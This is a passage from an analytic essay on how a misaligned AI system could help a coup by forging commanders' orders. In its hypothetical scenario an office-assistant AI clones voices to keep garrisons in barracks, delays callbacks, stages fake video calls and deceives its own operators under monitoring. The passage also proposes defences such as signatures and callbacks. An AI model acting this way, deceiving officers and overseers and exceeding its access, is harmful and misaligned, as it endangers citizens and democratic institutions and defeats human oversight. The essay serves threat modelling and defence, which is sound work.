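Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the closest proposal in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), though they worry mainly about people using advanced AI to seize power. They note that coups often succeed by seeming certain to succeed, and that someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could create that impression by breaking into military communications. In one of their scenarios, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it so that it tells everyone who consults it that the coup has broad military support and is already complete, and nobody in the armed forces seriously resists.

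An officer who receives a strange call might well ask an AI adviser whether the order makes sense, so hacking the adviser would corrupt one of his checks. Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to use systems from several independent companies when developing their AI. This would help if officers compared the advisers' answers and the advisers did not all draw on the same hacked reports.

A misaligned AI might not have to start a coup itself. Davidson and colleagues point out that plotters could use AI systems without knowing they are misaligned, and that these systems might help the plotters win and then take power from them. Their analysis concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts, but less advanced AI can forge a commander's voice.

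They also consider armies that have replaced soldiers with robots. A head of state who could not take control of the robots might still be able to stop them from intervening, which would have the same effect as a stand-down order. Robots could check a digital signature on every order without embarrassment or delay, but if they all ran the same software, a single flaw could stop them all from intervening.

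Military writers have discussed forged stand-down orders more directly. Fecteau, a US Army major, wrote an essay for the Army War College's website when deepfakes were still crude. He thought nothing would disrupt an enemy's decisions better than a deepfake that gave orders, told troops to stand down or showed a leader working with the enemy. He also imagined a false commander giving orders on a hacked video call. Brookings, a Washington think tank, lists forged orders from military leaders among the wartime uses of deepfakes. It expects intelligence agencies to use such tactics even though they will often fail. OODA Loop's *Is Voice Cloning the Next Weapon in Strategic Cyber Warfare?* suggests that an attacker could combine a hijacked Signal account with a cloned voice to issue false directives. These sources predict what a forger might try but provide no evidence of how soldiers would respond.

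Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, gave a more recent warning in August 2026. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reported it. According to a Ukrainian summary by InternetUA, Bradley said that AI could make any data doubtful and that people had played AI pranks on his staff. The summary mentions synthetic voices and cloned faces but not forged orders, and it does not describe anyone acting on a prank.

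Bradley also worried that hostile AI agents might quietly alter military databases from the inside. An officer who calls back to verify an order could then reach the impostor if he looks up his commander's number in an altered directory. A directory printed in peacetime would prevent that.

### Three hours in barracks

Suppose two candidates both claim to have won a presidential election, and parliament meets at 21:00 to decide who won. Five garrisons near the capital have orders to protect it. A small armed group plans to seize parliament, and an AI system that several ministries use for office work expects to fare better if the group succeeds. The system aims to keep all five garrisons in barracks until midnight. It can read the ministries' email and staff directories, but it has no military code table or signing key.

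| What the system needs | Why | The check that could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A channel | It has to reach every duty officer | The garrisons accept stand-down orders only over a network that requires a current code or signature |
| An identity | Each officer obeys particular commanders | Challenge and reply, or a question that the officer chooses himself |
| Knowledge of who obeys whom | An order from the wrong general would raise questions | A paper list of commanders for emergencies; the outgoing commander confirms any change |
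| A plausible order | The garrisons already have orders to protect parliament | The last authenticated order stands until an equally strong one cancels it |
| A way to delay callbacks | The real commander could end the deception in seconds | Several routes agreed beforehand; an unanswered call confirms nothing |

If the garrisons accept stand-down orders by ordinary telephone, a misaligned AI already has a way to deliver forged ones. It would also need to know who obeys whom, which is harder than it looks because the chain of command can change within hours during a crisis. The ministries' directories might still list a general whom the president replaced that afternoon. But this confusion can also help the AI, since a duty officer may not be sure that an unfamiliar general has no authority over him.

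A plausible forged order would have to sound like something a cautious commander might say, for instance that troops should stay off the streets because their presence would provoke violence. Few officers would find such an order suspicious, and armies may not have prepared them to. Even for nuclear forces, much less is public about how crews verify an order to stop than an order to launch.

Delaying callbacks is probably the hardest part. The system needs the other four things only while it gives the order, but for three hours it has to keep five headquarters from learning the truth. Each can try to reach several people through several channels. If the general's headquarters is half an hour away by road, an officer can drive there, ask him in person and be back by about 22:00. A system without human helpers could do very little to stop the officer.

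If the AI system instead drafts and routes orders inside the general's headquarters, it could send a false order with a valid signature over the right network, and codes would not expose it. The Turkish plotters likewise sent their directive over the army's own message system. The headquarters would need to require a person to read every order and release it with a key that the software cannot use, and a second person to approve any stand-down order in a crisis.

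### How many garrisons, and for how long

The main reason to think the plan could work is that it only requires soldiers to stay in barracks. Davidson and colleagues describe coups that needed very few troops because the rest of the army stayed out. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Other units may stay out because they fear bloodshed, because plotters have intimidated key people, or because nobody understands what is happening until it is too late. A commander who dreads firing on his own countrymen might welcome an order to stay in barracks, and so have little reason to examine it closely.

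A forged order to stay put adds little if most units would stay out anyway. It matters only for the garrisons that would otherwise have moved, and the system may have to deceive all of those. Suppose there are five such garrisons, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all five obey is only 33 per cent. If the armed group can cope with one garrison that disobeys, the chance of success rises to 74 per cent. If three of the five would have waited in any case, the system has to deceive only two, and its chance is 64 per cent. In practice the garrisons would all hear the same voice and the same story, so they would be more likely to all obey or all refuse than if they decided independently.

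It would also be hard to keep five headquarters deceived for three hours. Suppose each garrison has a 30 per cent chance each hour of reaching someone who knows the truth. One garrison will stay deceived for three hours 34 per cent of the time, but all five will do so only about one time in 200. For a single hour, the chance for all five is 17 per cent. If the system could reduce each garrison's hourly chance of learning the truth to 5 per cent, all five would stay deceived for the full three hours 46 per cent of the time. Fast, reliable callbacks can therefore help an army a great deal, even if its officers never get better at recognising cloned voices.

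A three-hour delay would be decisive only if, by midnight, the garrisons' commanders believed that the armed group had already won. Three hours could cover the most important part of a crisis. In Turkey, President Erdoğan appeared on television about two hours after the plotters sent their martial law directive, and in Seoul lawmakers voted within hours. But at midnight the garrisons would still have their weapons, and they would soon learn that someone had tricked them. The armed group would then have to hold parliament against them.

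A single refusal could ruin the plan. General Dündar's refusal did much to keep two corps out of the Turkish coup. However, a refusal exposes the forgery only if the officer warns others and they believe him. He would probably warn them over the same telephones that carried the forged order, and a neighbouring commander might take his voice for another clone and wait, which is what the forger wants. The warning helps much more if commanders keep following the last authenticated order, here to protect parliament, until someone resolves the conflicting messages.

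The system could also call company commanders directly, so that nobody had to rely on the duty officer's word. Each extra call would make the order seem more widely known, but it would also reach another person who might recognise it as false. In the Korean evacuation hoax of 2017, a warning reached people within an hour, soon enough to spoil a three-hour plan but perhaps not a one-hour one.

Calls also leave records, and the AI's operators might notice that a system deployed as an office assistant was phoning garrisons. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies monitor their systems in real time, log activity, and review the logs for patterns that appear only across sessions. A review the next morning would come too late to protect parliament. Under real-time monitoring, the AI would have to deceive its operators on the same evening as the garrisons.

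### Why officers might follow a false report

A forger can also lie about what other officers have done. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup want above all to avoid fighting one another, so most try to end up on the winning side. Davidson summarised the argument in an interview for the podcast episode *46* (Filan, 2025). On this view, a plotter's main task is to convince every unit that the others already support him. That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. The claim becomes more believable if nobody contradicts it.

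Suppose a commander deciding whether to join a coup gains one point if he backs the winner, loses four if he backs the loser, and scores zero if he waits. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, his expected score is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, for joining it and (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*, for opposing it. He will therefore join if he puts the coup's chances above 80 per cent, oppose it if he puts them below 20 per cent, and wait if he puts them in between.

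A forged report that raises his estimate from 10 to 30 per cent will stop him from defending the government, but it won't make him change sides. So forged signs of defection should be better at keeping troops in barracks than at getting them to change sides.

The points are invented, and real commanders also care about their oaths and the law. An army could discourage waiting by punishing it. If waiting loses the commander one point whoever wins, he will oppose the coup if he thinks its chance of success is below 40 per cent. But he will also join it if he thinks the chance is above 60 per cent, so the penalty works only if the government looks likely to survive.

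A forged report can also become true because people believe it. Suppose each of ten commanders would change sides if he believed that five of the others had. Since none has defected yet, all ten stay loyal. If each then receives a convincing forged report that five of the others have joined the plotters, all ten will change sides. An investigator who arrived the next day would find ten real defections and might never look for a forged report.

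The commanders could prevent this by calling two or three of the colleagues named in the report before doing anything. They would have to call quickly, because once a few commanders have acted on the false report, some of the colleagues they call will start to confirm it. A loyal general can also put his colleagues on television to say where they stand, as Dündar did.

Davidson described a tactic in which a plotter gathers the top commanders, tells them that they have all agreed to a coup, and waits to see whether anyone objects. Each commander may stay silent because the others do. A misaligned AI could stage such a meeting for one real general at a time, using a fake video conference like the one that deceived Arup's employee, in which cloned colleagues appear to agree. The general could protect himself by leaving the call and phoning one of the real colleagues on a known number.

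Davidson told Filan that secret control of 10 per cent of a country's military AI systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a confused constitutional crisis. Making military AI stay out of any political dispute could therefore help a plotter, though designers might think it the safest choice.

False reports of coups are common on social media. *Inside the Coup that Never Happened*, by the West African journalism organisation CJID, traces a false rumour of a coup in Côte d'Ivoire in May 2025. One video spreading it received more than 312,600 views on X, and another post used footage of gunfire from the conflict between India and Pakistan. The fact-checkers at DUBAWA found that a similar claim used a 14-year-old video. They also examined a deepfake of an army officer who seemed to expose a plot in Burkina Faso. The Côte d'Ivoire rumour did not lead to a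 coup, but this is weak evidence about what a private message to a commander might do, because soldiers in the capital could see that the streets were calm, and most viewers were probably not soldiers.

### Gabon and the liar's dividend

Writers on the liar's dividend, the advantage of dismissing genuine recordings as fakes, often cite Gabon. President Ali Bongo left the country in October 2018 for medical treatment, and for months the public saw only a few photographs and a silent video of him. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that the vice-president announced on 9 December that Bongo had suffered a stroke. The government then released a video of Bongo's New Year's address. His face looked stiff, and he blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against Bongo, called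 the video a deepfake.

Early on 7 January 2019, soldiers in Gabon went on state radio and announced a "national restoration council". Their coup failed within hours. According to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019), government forces arrested its leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, and killed two of his soldiers.

The video was probably genuine. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told Mother Jones that something looked wrong, while the detection company Deeptrace did not think it was a deepfake, but neither was certain. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* notes that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be fake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Marc Ona Essangui, a Gabonese activist who distrusted the government's account of Bongo's health, also thought the man in the video was Bongo and that a stroke could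 explain the changes.

It is less clear that suspicion of a deepfake caused the coup attempt. Mother Jones writes that the soldiers cited the video's oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president, and Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* calls the video one of the triggers. But in DW's report, Obiang said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. That complaint is about his health, and a genuine video of a sick man supports it better than a fake would. Fecteau cites Gabon as proof that the mere accusation of a deepfake can cause unrest, but it is better evidence that one video cannot restore trust after months of silence. Zelensky was in a much stronger position in 2022 because he posted videos daily.

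A commander who stayed in barracks out of caution can call a genuine order fake, or later say that a general's cloned voice told him to stay, which may be hard to disprove. A misaligned AI might benefit even if nobody believed its forgeries, because garrisons that knew false orders were circulating might hesitate over the real order to move.

Digital signatures would remove most of these excuses. A commander who received a validly signed order could not easily call it a fake, and one who claimed to have obeyed a signed stand-down order would have to produce it.

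### Trials of AI persuasion

AI has become very good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

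The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters because it could deliver more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to replies of human length and speed, it made only about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say on the telephone, which is longer than a duty officer would expect a commander to speak when giving an order. The AI would therefore lose much of this advantage in a spoken order but keep it in a text exchange.

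Two of the other results may matter more to an officer who questions an order. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so an AI that invents a reason for staying in barracks might be as convincing as a commander with a real one. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points a median of ten months later. That matters in an election campaign, but an officer would only have to believe a forged order until midnight for it to work.

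A misaligned AI might instead try to influence officers gradually, long before a crisis. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion therefore looks like a poor way to prepare a garrison for a coup, although officers' loyalties may respond differently from opinions about economic policy.

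Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* that AI callers discussed politics by phone with 4,300 American adults, and that male and female voices were about equally persuasive. However, the callers were trying to change opinions, and a familiar commander's voice could matter much more than a stranger's.

None of these experiments tested obedience to a superior. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A forged order is manipulation. The duty officer need not agree that staying in barracks is wise if he believes his commander ordered it. He also faces punishment if he disobeys a real order, whereas study participants can change their minds or keep a pound without consequences.

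Success in experiments may also not carry over to real life. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion is having a comparable effect outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this may be because an AI still has to get past the authentication systems that control access to its targets. A forger would face the same obstacle with a garrison that accepts orders only over an authenticated network.

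Persuasive skill would probably matter most when the officer says he will call back. The caller could then invent reasons not to, such as a compromised switchboard or a general who must not be disturbed. An army could measure how well this works by having AI and human callers try to talk trained duty officers out of a callback during an exercise.
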